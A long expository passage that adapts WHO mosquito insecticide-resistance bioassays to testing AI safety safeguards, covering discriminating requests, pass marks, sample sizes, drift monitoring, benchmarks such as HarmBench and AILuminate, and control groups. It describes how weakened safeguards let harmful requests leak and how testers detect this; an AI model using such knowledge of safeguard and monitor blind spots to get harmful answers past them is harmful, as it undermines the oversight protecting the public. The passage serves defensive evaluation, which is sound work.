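| *Aedes aegypti* | 10 | 15 |

For *Anopheles gambiae*, WHO's dose is 10 micrograms, a little over half the 18 that Ando and colleagues proposed. A mosquito that survives 10 micrograms but dies at 18 counts as resistant by WHO's standard but susceptible by the earlier one. Countries that started at 18 can't directly compare their old results with new ones at 10, because a fall in mortality might come from the lower concentration alone.

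### Why the colony must be unexposed

The derivation works only if the colony is susceptible. WHO defines a susceptible population as one that has not been under insecticidal pressure and in which resistant individuals are absent or rare.

Suppose that 2% of the invented colony were resistant, with lethal thresholds ten times as high as the others'. To kill 99.9% of the colony, the tester would have to kill 95% of the resistant mosquitoes, which takes about 26 micrograms. The discriminating concentration is twice that dose, so it would be about 52 micrograms instead of 11.8. At 11.8 micrograms, 38% of the resistant mosquitoes would survive, but at 52 almost none would. A small amount of resistance in the baseline colony is therefore enough to make the test almost unable to detect the same resistance in the field.

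The tester needs to know which mosquitoes are susceptible before having a test for susceptibility. Researchers avoid this circularity by using other evidence, such as a colony's history and genetic tests for known resistance mutations.

### When one dose is not enough

A mosquito inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, so it may have no copies, one copy or two copies of a resistance mutation. One dose can separate resistant mosquitoes from susceptible ones if the mutation is dominant, meaning one copy protects as well as two, or recessive, meaning one copy gives no protection. But some mutations are only partly dominant, so mosquitoes with one copy have intermediate resistance. WHO notes that two doses may then be needed, and gives the example of the insecticide dieldrin. Paper with 0.4% dieldrin kills only the mosquitoes without the mutation, while paper with 4% also kills those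 with one copy.

Hardstone, Lazzaro and Scott (2009), in *The effect of three environmental conditions on the fitness of cytochrome P450*, show what the extra dose can reveal. They crossed a susceptible strain of *Culex* mosquitoes with a permethrin-resistant strain and followed the resistance mutation in cages for 12 generations. They tested larvae at 0.0078 and 1 microgram of permethrin per millilitre to distinguish those with no copies of the mutation, one copy and two copies. In one cold cage, 68% of the larvae in the last generation had one copy and none had two. In another cold cage, 49% of the larvae in the fourth generation had one copy and 30% had two. With the lower dose alone, the two cages would have looked similar, with 68% and 79% survival, even though only the second had fully resistant larvae.

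### What makes a request discriminating

The counterpart for an AI system is a request that a sound safeguard almost always blocks and a weakened one often lets through. It plays the same role as the partly resistant mosquitoes from Busia that revealed the weaker net in the tests by Ismail and colleagues.

This example uses three kinds of request. Blatant requests are clearly harmful and very easy to recognise. Discriminating requests are just as harmful, but only a safeguard in good order catches them reliably. Borderline requests are so similar to acceptable ones that even a sound safeguard lets many through. The block rates below are invented.

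| Kind of request | Sound version blocks | Weakened version blocks | Leaks per 100, sound | Leaks per 100, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 99.9% | 99% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Discriminating | 99.5% | 70% | 0.5 | 30 |
| Borderline | 80% | 40% | 20 | 60 |

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests of one kind and uses WHO's 98% threshold, so that three or more leaks raise an alarm. If the outcomes are independent, the weakened version would pass the blatant set about 92% of the time. It would almost always fail the discriminating set, which the sound version would fail only about once in 70 rounds. The sound version would fail the borderline set every time.

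The tester could still use the borderline set by choosing a lower mark for it, since 20 leaks are easy to tell apart from 60. But a company may have good reasons to answer more borderline requests. If it decides to be less strict about medical questions, for example, the borderline score might fall from 80% to 65% with no loss of protection against serious harm. The tester would then have to work out which responses had changed and whether the change was right.

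A single leak on a borderline request is also much weaker evidence that the safeguard has declined. Such a leak is 3 times as likely from the weakened version as from the sound one, compared with 10 times for a blatant request and 60 times for a discriminating request. Likewise, in the mosquito test, a survivor is useful evidence of resistance only if a susceptible mosquito would almost certainly have died.

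Adding easy requests to a set makes it less sensitive. With 90 blatant requests and 10 discriminating ones, the sound version would block 99.9% and the weakened version 96.1%. That gap is under 4 percentage points, compared with almost 30 for the discriminating requests alone. A reader who saw only the 96.1% might well find it reassuring.

A separate set of blatant requests is still worth keeping, because those would get through too if a fault switched the safeguards off. If only discriminating requests get through, that suggests a weakened safeguard, and if both kinds do, that suggests a missing one, much as the two doses of dieldrin separate partial from full resistance.

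### Finding such requests

WHO needs only susceptible mosquitoes to set a discriminating concentration, because a tester can raise the concentration until they die. A tester can't double the difficulty of a request, and a weakened version of the safeguards might still block a request that a sound version blocks. Testers therefore need both versions to choose the requests.

A company could collect many candidate requests across the subjects it cares about and send each one repeatedly to a version of its system whose safeguards it has good reason to think work. It would discard any that get past the safeguards more than very rarely. It would then send the rest to versions it has deliberately weakened, for instance by raising a filter's threshold or using a model with less refusal training, and keep those that often get through. It would need several weakened versions because a request that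 exposes one fault may miss another. For example, a request about fraud may expose lost refusal training but not a fault in a filter that looks only for weapons.

Outside testers can do this with models that anyone can download, but the requests they select may not distinguish stronger safeguards from weaker ones in a company's own system. They would have to treat the selection as a first guess and drop the requests that never show a difference.

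Chance can distort any such selection. Suppose 1,000 candidates each get past the sound version 30% of the time, and the tester sends each one five times. About 168 of them will be blocked all five times and look safe to include. With 20 attempts each, only about one would be blocked every time. The tester should also rerun the chosen requests before using them and take the baseline from that second run, because the first run will overstate how reliably they are blocked.

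As with exposed colonies, the supposedly sound version may already be weak on some subject. If so, requests that would reveal the weakness will get past the safeguard during selection, and the tester will throw them out as too hard. The weak version will then get an excellent score on the finished set. Genetic tests can help check a mosquito colony, but no comparable test exists for a safeguard, so the tester has to rely on other evidence, such as expert attempts to defeat it and records of misuse.

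Exam designers solve a related problem. In item response theory, the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases, and the steepness of the curve is called the question's discrimination. Some versions of the theory use the same Φ for this curve as the probit model. Designers prefer questions whose curves are steep near the ability they want to test for, and a tester wants much the same from requests.

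### How existing sets compare

HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the best-known collections. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Mazeika's team used it to test which attacks and defences worked across a range of models, and did not choose the requests to reveal a decline in one system. In their plain wording, the requests could separate models with thorough refusal training from models with little. But Meta's Llama 2 chat models already refused nearly all of them in 2024, so a tester could not be sure that a moderate weakening would have shown. The collection is also public, so developers can train on it. It is now mainly useful as history, or as a source of blatant requests.

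AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, is closer to the mosquito test because it has reference systems. It covers 12 hazard categories and keeps half of its 24,000 requests private. A system's grade depends mostly on how its share of violating answers compares with that of a reference built from openly available models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference's share, and "Very Good" means less than half. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute standard. It requires under 0.1% violating answers, which happens to match the 99.9% in WHO's rule. No system earned an "Excellent" at the launch.

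Testing a reference system alongside the system being evaluated is sensible, but AILuminate's grades are too broad to detect drift. If the reference gave unsafe responses to 4% of requests, a system could go from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase, and still be graded "Very Good". A tester using AILuminate for repeated checks would have to compare the underlying percentages, and would still need to know which requests produce different results when a safeguard weakens.

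Developers also publish refusal scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and these scores have been close to the maximum for some time. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to about 98.8% of plainly violating requests, up from 97.3% for Claude Opus 4. Later that year OpenAI described its standard tests as relatively saturated and reported results on a harder set, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

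A set of requests can score near the ceiling and still be useful. In the invented example, a sound version should block 99.5% of the discriminating requests and 99.9% of the blatant ones, so a published figure of 99% or more could come from a very sensitive set or a nearly useless one. The developer can tell which by weakening the safeguards on purpose and measuring how far the score falls. OpenAI's harder set is better for measuring improvement because it leaves room for scores to rise. For raising an alarm, it may behave more like the borderline requests, since its makers chose cases that normally working models were already getting wrong.

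## Pass marks, sample sizes and false alarms

A tester with a good set of requests still has to decide how large a fall in the block rate counts as a change. For mosquitoes, WHO uses a pass mark of 98% on about 100 insects. Under the same rule, safeguards tested with 100 requests would pass with two leaks and fail with three. The tester can use simple probability to work out what such a rule can detect and how often it raises a false alarm.

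### What a pass mark of 98% detects

Suppose that each of 100 requests leaks with probability p, and that the outcome of one request has no bearing on the outcome of another. The number of leaks, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k).

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 requests leak. It equals 1 for no leaks, 100 for one and 4,950 for two. If the true block rate is 99%, p is 0.01, and the chances of zero, one and two leaks are 0.366, 0.370 and 0.185. These add up to 0.921, so the system passes about 92% of the time. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other block rates, sorted into WHO's three classes.

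| True block rate | Pass (0–2 leaks) | Retest (3–10 leaks) | Fail outright (11 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.1% | 7.9% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 67.7% | 32.3% | under 0.1% |
| 97% | 42.0% | 58.0% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 11.8% | 87.0% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 58.1% | 41.7% |

The rule almost never misses a fall to 90%, but it often misses a fall from 99% to 97%. That smaller fall triples the number of leaks, yet the safeguard still passes 42% of the time.

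A pass is also weak evidence that the true block rate is 98% or more. If the true leak rate were 6.2%, the tester would still see two or fewer leaks about one time in 20, so a pass alone can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. No result on 100 requests can establish a block rate of 98% with that confidence, because even blocking all 100 is consistent with a leak rate of almost 3%. The tester would need at least 149 requests, all of them blocked.

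Under WHO's rule, a mosquito population counts as susceptible until enough mosquitoes survive the insecticide. A company that wants to certify its safeguards has to start from the opposite assumption, that they fail too often until testing shows otherwise. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops tests of this kind, which check whether a model's failure rate is below a set tolerance and allow for mistakes by the AI judge that scores the answers.

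### Twelve rounds a year

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with every round. If the true block rate stays at 99%, each round has about an 8% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of passing all 12 monthly rounds is 0.921^12, or 37%. The tester therefore has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

WHO's remedy is to repeat the test. The probability of two failures in a row is 0.079², or 0.63%, which lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 7%. But requiring two failures also makes real changes harder to detect. At a true block rate of 97%, a single test fails 58% of the time, while two in a row fail only 34% of the time.

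Another remedy is to carry evidence over from one round to the next. Factories have long done this with the cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The tester could keep a running total that starts at zero. Each month the tester adds the number of leaks and subtracts two, which is midway between the one leak expected at 99% and the three expected at 97%. The tester resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it reaches three. Five leaks in one month are enough for an alarm, and so are three leaks a month for three months in a row.

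| Rule, with 100 requests a month | Chance of a false alarm in a year at 99% | Average months to an alarm at 97% | Average months to an alarm at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more leaks | 63% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Three or more leaks, confirmed by a retest | 7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Five or more leaks | 4% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Running total reaches three | 7% | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The chart and the retest have about the same rate of false alarms. The retest detects a fall slightly sooner, but it uses more requests. After a fall to 97%, the tester would send about 470 requests on average before the retest raised an alarm, compared with about 340 for the chart. The difference matters if experts have to read every answer. Raising the limit to five leaks also prevents most false alarms, but then a fall to 97% goes unnoticed for more than five months on average.

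*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends these methods for monitoring deployed language models, including their refusal behaviour. Whichever statistic the tester uses, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect a real change.

Some newer methods limit the chance of a false alarm, however many rounds are run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that checks an answer step by step as a model writes it. The method calculates how many times more probable the data so far would be if something were wrong than if all were well, and raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

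The same idea works for monthly rounds. To compare a leak rate of 3% with one of 1%, the tester starts the ratio at 1, then multiplies it by 3 for every leak and by 0.97/0.99 for every block. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however many rounds are run. Three months with three leaks each bring the ratio to about 52, which is enough to raise the alarm.

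This version can be slow to detect a change because earlier months with few leaks keep the ratio low. A month with one leak multiplies the ratio by 0.4, so a year of such months reduces it to about 1/64,000. If the safeguards then weakened and leaked three times a month, the ratio would take 11 months to reach 20. The cumulative sum chart would raise an alarm in three months, because its total can't fall below zero. But the chart doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and would raise one about every 13 years on average.

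### How many trials a rare failure needs

If the safeguard blocks all n requests, the highest leak rate p that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is approximately 3/n. This limit is about 3% for 100 requests and about 0.3% for 1,000.

The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. That number is 299 for a failure that occurs 1% of the time and 2,995 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. A tester would therefore need about 3,000 requests without a leak to show that a system met the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's "Excellent" grade.

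In a 1986 paper on designing insecticide resistance monitoring programmes, Richard Roush and Gary Miller argued that a single discriminating dose detects rare resistance with fewer insects than a full mortality curve does, because the curve requires testing many insects at doses that can't separate resistant from susceptible ones. They also showed how quickly the required sample grows as resistance gets rarer. *Monitoring insecticide resistance*, by the industry committee IRAC, cites their paper for the principle that a programme should settle its goals first and derive the sensitivity it needs from them.

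The sample has to be far larger when resistance is recessive. Suppose the gene has a frequency of 3%, the level that European monitoring of insect-resistant maize is meant to detect. If insects mate at random, the share with the two copies needed to survive is 0.03², or 0.09%. A test then needs about 3,300 insects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one survivor. If one copy were enough, 5.9% of the insects would survive and the test would need only 50.

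A test on 100 mosquitoes therefore detects recessive resistance very late. For a population to fail the test half the time, about 2.7% of its mosquitoes must survive, which requires a gene frequency of about 16% if the gene is recessive but only 1.3% if it is dominant. Dusfour, Vontas and colleagues (2019) warn in *Management of insecticide resistance in the major Aedes vectors of arboviruses* that tests on live insects often detect resistance only once the genes are already common, especially if they are recessive. Genetic tests can find them earlier. Brazil's dengue programme replaced the pyrethroids it sprayed against adult mosquitoes after a survey found resistance genes across the country, even in places where tests on live insects had not confirmed resistance.

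AI safeguards have a similar problem when a harmful request gets through only if two layers both fail. Suppose an input filter misses 3% of harmful requests and the model behind it, tested without the filter, answers 3%. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.09% of requests get through, and an outside tester again needs about 3,300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the filter and the model tend to fail on the same requests, the rate could be as high as 3%. Testing each layer separately therefore can't replace testing the whole system.

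Unlike mosquito testers, the company can test each layer separately. With the filter switched off, 99 requests give it a 95% chance of seeing the model fail, and another 99 do the same for the filter alone. Separate tests also show when one layer has weakened, even if the other still blocks the requests it lets through. An outside tester can do something similar only by guessing the condition under which a layer fails. For example, a tester who suspects that the filter fails in one language can send the whole set in that language instead of waiting for the combination to turn up by chance.

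### When 100 answers are not 100 trials

All these figures assume independent trials. A tester who sends ten requests ten times each also gets 100 answers, but they give less information about harmful requests in general than answers to 100 different requests would. If the safeguards handle the subject of one request badly, they may fail all ten times it is sent. Testing the hundred sibling mosquitoes has a similar problem.

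If each request gets m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same request, the variance of the block rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if every answer were to a different request. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 5.5, so 100 answers to ten requests give about as precise an estimate as one answer to each of 18 different requests. If all ten answers to each request always had the same outcome, the 100 answers would be no more precise than one answer to each of the ten requests.

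Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced the standard correction for such clusters to language model testing. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the corrected standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was three times the uncorrected one. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice the uncorrected one. Padding out a safeguard test with translations or rewordings of a few requests should have the same effect. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such corrections, notes that two test results for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

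Whether the correction is needed depends on what the tester wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance variation. Prediction noise occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from choosing one set of questions over others that would have served equally well. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions, as in a driving test with published questions, can ignore data noise.

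A tester who wants to know whether the safeguards still treat the fixed set as before is in the same position. For that purpose, repeated answers to one request are useful, and the binomial calculation may exaggerate the risk of false alarms. If one request in 100 always leaks and the others never do, the block rate will be exactly 99% every month, with no false alarms. The 63% applies if every request leaks 1% of the time, and it is the highest risk for an unchanged system with an average block rate of 99% and independent answers.

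WHO requires new mosquitoes for a retest because the first sample may have been unrepresentative. With a fixed set of requests, testers can check whether an unlucky run of answers caused the failure by sending the same requests again. They need new requests only to make a claim about harmful requests in general.

Results can also vary from day to day for reasons that affect every trial at once. Mechan, Praulins and colleagues (2024), in *Power calculation for mosquito bioassays*, exposed 10,258 susceptible mosquitoes over 29 days to a concentration of permethrin meant to kill half of them. Tubes tested on the same day gave similar results, but days differed widely. The researchers estimated that mortality would be between about 23% and 77% on only two days in three. The treated paper also wears out with use. With a resistant strain, mortality fell from 78% on a paper's first use to 45% on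 its fourth, although WHO allows six uses. A binomial calculation includes none of this variation, so the error rates it gives are too low.

AI systems vary in this way too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that scores for an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. A drop of that size could take an unchanged system from 99% to 96%, below WHO's pass mark.

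Sending more requests does not remove an error that they all share. Suppose the requests contribute a standard error of one point and the day's conditions contribute another point. With a hundred times as many requests, the first error shrinks to a tenth of a point but the second stays at one, so a margin of error calculated from the requests alone becomes far too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests of safety and political ideology the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety test, most of the missing error came from the choice of AI judge. Spreading a round over several days and servers reduces the rest by averaging out some of the shared errors.

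### Comparing versions request by request

A tester who sends the same requests to two versions can compare the outcomes one request at a time. This is more powerful than comparing two block rates, because some requests are hard for both versions and the comparison cancels that shared difficulty. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference between versions A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

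The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two versions tend to leak on the same requests, so the uncertainty falls.

For example, suppose the old version leaks on 20 of 1,000 requests and the new one on 30. If we treat these as two separate samples, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) is about 0.15, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose 19 requests leaked both times. Then 11 requests leaked only on the new version and one only on the old. If nothing had changed, each of those 12 would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be 0.006. If only five requests had leaked both times, the split would be 25 to 15, and the p-value would again be about 0.15.

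As with the baseline for a new set, the old version's outcomes should come from a run made after the tester chose the requests.

Wang illustrates the method's gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, scores from two separate samples must differ by 11 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. The gain for safeguards may be smaller, because a request that is blocked every time has no prediction noise to average away.

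A very small set of requests can reliably detect only large drifts, even when the answers are paired. Kaplan sent 35 requests from HarmBench to several versions of two open models and paired the answers. The smallest drift that such a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a 5% risk of false alarm and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. For the 35 requests, this was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. One model refused 87% of the requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterward, a drop that was within the noise. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many requests, so detecting a change of 5 points would take roughly 170 to 760 requests.

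Kaplan also compared every version with a second run of itself. The method never flagged a change in the 40 comparisons on harmful requests. On a larger set of questions about self-interest, it flagged a change in two of 40 comparisons, as expected with a 5% error rate. When a comparison shows no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. Testers of safeguards could usefully do the same, since a test with 35 requests can miss a serious decline.

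### Do 98% and 90% make sense for AI?

The 98% mark makes sense for mosquitoes because WHO pairs it with a dose that should kill practically every susceptible one. Even if one susceptible mosquito in 1,000 survived, three or more survivors in 100 would occur only about once in 6,500 tests. The mark therefore leaves room for a testing mistake or an unusual insect without causing many false alarms. A chatbot that normally blocks 99% of harmful requests has no such margin, so it fails one round in 13.

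The 90% mark is more of a convention. WHO set the threshold for confirmed resistance at 80% until 2013, and a Chinese national standard from 2010 still does, according to *Detection of insecticide resistance and knockdown resistance (kdr) mutations in Aedes albopictus*, which applied the standard to tiger mosquitoes. A population with 85% mortality is resistant under the 90% threshold but only possibly resistant under the 80% one. Test conditions can also change a population's classification. Glunt and colleagues (2014) found that WHO's criteria could class a single population of *Anopheles stephensi* as susceptible or resistant, depending on the temperature during exposure.

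For AI, a percentage means even less by itself, because it depends on which requests are used. The model that refused 87% of Kaplan's requests was unmodified, so its safeguards would have counted as broken under WHO's pass marks on the day it was released.

Failures also have different consequences in the two fields. Malaria control can still work if 2% of mosquitoes survive, since it aims to reduce the number of infectious bites. One leaked answer about a dangerous weapon could matter more than thousands about petty fraud, but a block rate counts them equally. A system that receives a million harmful requests a month and blocks 98% of them still gives harmful help 20,000 times. A user can also ask again, and if each answer independently has a 2% chance of leaking, ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one leak.

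There is still a case for borrowing the form of WHO's rule. Its marks are public, they apply to everybody, and WHO fixed them before anyone saw the results, so a government can't redefine resistance after a bad year. A company that chooses its own mark after each round could always justify a pass. The middle band is also useful because it limits second tests to doubtful results.

The tester should set the pass mark and sample size based on the system's normal leak rate, the smallest decline that would matter, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a sound version leaks on 0.5% of requests and the tester wants to catch a rise to 5%. With 200 separate requests a month and an alarm at five or more leaks, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 4%, and each round has a 97% chance of catching the rise. The resulting pass mark happens to be 98%, the same as WHO's. With only 100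 requests, that pass mark would give a 16% chance of a false alarm in a year and an 88% chance of catching the rise in each round.

For a more dangerous subject, the tester might want to catch a rise in the leak rate from 0.1% to 1%. To keep nearly the same error rates, the tester would need 1,000 requests a month. The alarm would still be set at five leaks, so the pass mark would be 99.6%.

This approach fails for the most serious subjects. If a company could tolerate only one leak in a million requests, it would need about three million blocked requests to show it met that standard. Nobody is likely to write that many distinct requests about one weapon, so on such subjects the tester should investigate every leak, whatever the block rate.

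## Control groups and scoring

WHO's pass mark is meant to count deaths caused by the insecticide, but some mosquitoes may have died of heat, hunger or rough handling. Likewise, a request can produce no harmful help because a server failed or because the model lacked the knowledge to answer. The tester needs controls to separate these cases from requests the safeguards blocked, and a reliable way to decide which answers count as harmful.

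### Deaths that the insecticide did not cause

In WHO's procedure, about 50 mosquitoes go through the same steps as the others, but without insecticide. If fewer than 5% of them die, the tester leaves the result as it is. If more than 20% die, the tester discards the test and repeats it. From 5% to 20%, the tester corrects the result with a formula from Abbott's *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (1925):

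corrected mortality = (T − C) / (1 − C).

T is the mortality with insecticide and C the mortality without it, both as shares between 0 and 1.

Abbott's formula can be derived by assuming that the insecticide and other causes of death act independently. If other causes would kill a share C of the mosquitoes and the insecticide would kill a share P, the share that survives both is (1 − C)(1 − P). Setting this equal to 1 − T, where T is the share of exposed mosquitoes that die, and solving for P gives P = (T − C)/(1 − C). For example, if 91% of exposed mosquitoes and 10% of unexposed ones die, the corrected mortality is 0.81/0.90, or 90%.

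The corrected mortality can be wrong if the causes of death are not independent. Suppose the insecticide would kill 90% of a mosquito population, and 10% would die without it. If those 10% are frail mosquitoes that the insecticide would also have killed, total mortality is 90%, and the formula corrects it to 88.9%. If they are instead the resistant mosquitoes, perhaps because resistance has weakened them, every mosquito dies, the corrected mortality is 100%, and the test misses the resistance.

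The 5% cut-off also creates a small jump in the results. Suppose 98 of 100 exposed mosquitoes die. If two of the 50 unexposed ones die, control mortality is 4% and the population passes. If three die, control mortality is 6%, so the result is corrected to 97.9% and the tester has to repeat the test.

The correction adds uncertainty too, because control mortality, C, is itself estimated from a few dozen insects. *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data* (Rosenheim and Hoy, 1989) criticises the practice of attaching the uncorrected result's variance to the corrected one, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. For example, if 85 of 100 exposed mosquitoes die and control mortality is 15% among 50 mosquitoes, the corrected mortality is 82.4%, with a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 before the correction. About 80%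 of the publications that Praulins and colleagues reviewed did not report how many control mosquitoes they used, so readers often can't check the controls.

### Harmless requests as a control

An AI system that refused everything would block 100% of harmful requests, so a tester also needs to send harmless ones. The best comparison is a matched set, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words. For example, the tester might pair a request for help poisoning someone with a question about which medicines are dangerous to take together. The tester should send both sets on the same day through the same accounts.

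Suppose the system blocks 96% of the harmful requests and 15% of the harmless ones. If we treat the 15% as control mortality, Abbott's formula gives a corrected block rate of (0.96 − 0.15)/0.85, or 95.3%.

That correction would be valid if the system blocked 15% of all requests for reasons unrelated to their content. An overloaded server that returns errors at random would fit this description, although the tester could resend those requests. Over-refusal usually depends on content. A filter may block the question about medicines because it resembles a request for help with poisoning, and the same score and threshold block the harmful request. Because the two blocks have a common cause, the first is not a background rate to subtract from the second. A harmful request blocked for a poor reason is also still blocked, so in this example 4% of the harmful requests leaked, not the 4.7% that the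 corrected figure implies.

The corrected figure can also hide how many harmless requests a version blocks. A version that blocked 98% of harmful requests and 57.5% of harmless ones would also get 95.3%, although it would be useless for most legitimate questions on these subjects. WHO's 20% limit on deaths among unexposed mosquitoes doesn't apply here either, because deaths above that limit indicate a faulty test, while a system that blocks 30% of harmless requests may have been tested correctly and the result should be reported as a finding about the system.

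The tester should therefore report the two rates side by side. Together they can also help to show whether a system has become better at recognising harm or merely stricter. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions, treats harmful and harmless requests as two overlapping bell curves of scores, with a threshold above which the system blocks. The distance between the curves is

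d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of harmful requests blocked, F is the share of harmless ones blocked, and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the probit model. For 96% and 15%, d′ is about 2.8. If the company only lowers the threshold until the system blocks 98% of harmful requests, d′ stays the same and the share of harmless requests blocked rises to about 23%. If that share stays at 15% instead, the system has become better at telling the two kinds apart. This model is crude for a system with several layers of safeguards, so d′ should supplement the two rates and not replace them.

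### Harmful requests without a safeguard

If a blocked request corresponds to a dead mosquito, the closest counterpart of an unexposed mosquito is a harmful request sent to a model without safeguards. Some requests would get no harmful help even without safeguards, because the model lacks the knowledge or misunderstands the question. These requests raise the block rate even though the safeguards had no effect on them.

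Suppose the model without safeguards responds harmlessly to 40 of 100 requests and the deployed system to 96. Abbott's formula gives (0.96 − 0.40)/0.60, or 93.3%. The correction makes sense here because, if the four harmful responses came from the 60 requests that elicited harm without safeguards, the safeguards stopped 56 of those 60, which is also 93.3%. The tester can check whether they did by sending the same requests to both systems. Insecticide tests don't allow this check, because the same mosquito can't be in both the exposed group and the control group.

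This control matters more as models improve. Suppose a successor model could give harmful help on 90 of the 100 requests, and its safeguards still stopped 93.3% of those. It would give harmful help on the other six, so the block rate would fall from 96% to 94% even though the safeguards were as effective as before. Both figures are useful, because the danger to the public would still be greater.

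Some developers keep versions of their models without refusal training, often called helpful-only models, to test for dangerous abilities. An outside tester would have to use a freely downloadable model, which may be more or less capable than the system under test. On the most dangerous subjects, running this control produces material that few people should see, so the company would have to restrict access to it.

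### A susceptible colony alongside

Deaths among unexposed mosquitoes can reveal rough handling, but not a dose too weak or a room too cold for the insecticide to work. WHO requires chlorfenapyr tests to include a susceptible colony, which can reveal these problems. The test uses 12 bottles of 25 mosquitoes each, with four treated and two untreated bottles for the wild mosquitoes and the same for the colony. If 85% of the wild mosquitoes and 99% of the colony die, the result counts towards resistance. If only 90% of the colony die, it does not, because something other than resistance is helping mosquitoes survive.

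Chlorfenapyr needs this extra control because it becomes toxic only after the insect's own metabolism converts it. Oxborough, N'Guessan and colleagues (2015), in *The activity of the pyrrole insecticide chlorfenapyr in mosquito bioassay*, exposed susceptible mosquitoes to seven pieces of treated netting. The pieces killed between 12% and 45% of the mosquitoes at 22 °C, and between 82% and 100% at 27 °C. Even within the range that WHO allows, going from 25 to 29 °C multiplied the odds of death by about ten, which is enough to raise mortality from 50% to 91%. For a pyrethroid, the effect of temperature was small enough to be due to chance. Chlorfenapyr killed 65% of susceptible mosquitoes within 24 hours of a daytime exposure, compared with 92% after one at night, when mosquitoes are more active.

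Parallel tests are useful for other insecticides too. In *Laboratory evaluation of the regeneration time, efficacy and wash-resistance of PermaNet Dual*, a pyrethroid killed only 4 of 99 mosquitoes from the resistant Covè strain but all 98 from the susceptible Kisumu strain, so weak paper can't explain why the Covè mosquitoes survived. Innovation to Impact's *Recommended updates to the WHO susceptibility bioassay method* advises testers to run a well-characterised reference strain alongside field mosquitoes. Yet 44% of the publications in the review by Praulins and colleagues used field mosquitoes alone.

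The colony is an imperfect check. Colonies kept for decades tend to be less fit than wild mosquitoes, and *Determination of the discriminating concentration of chlorfenapyr (pyrrole)* reports that chlorfenapyr kills colony mosquitoes at lower concentrations. In a slightly cold room, the insecticide might therefore still kill the whole colony but not all the wild mosquitoes.

For an AI system, the counterpart of the insect colony is the reference version, which the tester runs in every round with the same requests, accounts and scoring. If its block rate on the fixed set changes, the test has changed, since the reference version's safeguards have not. But a reference version that blocks nearly everything may have the same weakness as the colony, because its score could stay near 100% even after a change in the test that would alter a weaker system's results.

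### Biases that an untreated control misses

An additive can bias a test even when the control group looks healthy. The insecticide clothianidin tends to crystallise in the bottle, which reduces how much the mosquitoes absorb, so WHO's procedure adds a product based on rapeseed oil. *Vegetable oil-based surfactants are adjuvants that enhance the efficacy of neonicotinoid insecticides* (Ashu, Fouet and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar additive, linseed oil soap, on resistant mosquitoes from a farm in Cameroon. Clothianidin alone killed 30% of them, while the same dose with 1% soap killed all of them. Soap without insecticide killed at most 4%, so the control group did not reveal that the soap made the insecticide more effective.

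That comparison used a high dose, 150 micrograms per bottle, which Ashu and colleagues had taken from tests without soap. But 8 micrograms with half as much soap also killed every mosquito. A tester using the mixture would have called a resistant population susceptible. The effect depended on the insecticide, since soap made no significant difference with two pyrethroids.

A chatbot's standing instructions could have a similar effect. Suppose a tester's account includes an instruction that the users are schoolchildren. The chatbot might answer the harmless control requests as usual but refuse more of the harmful ones, so the controls would look normal while the block rate would be higher than it is for ordinary users. To avoid this, the tester has to run the set with the instructions that real users have, and record them.

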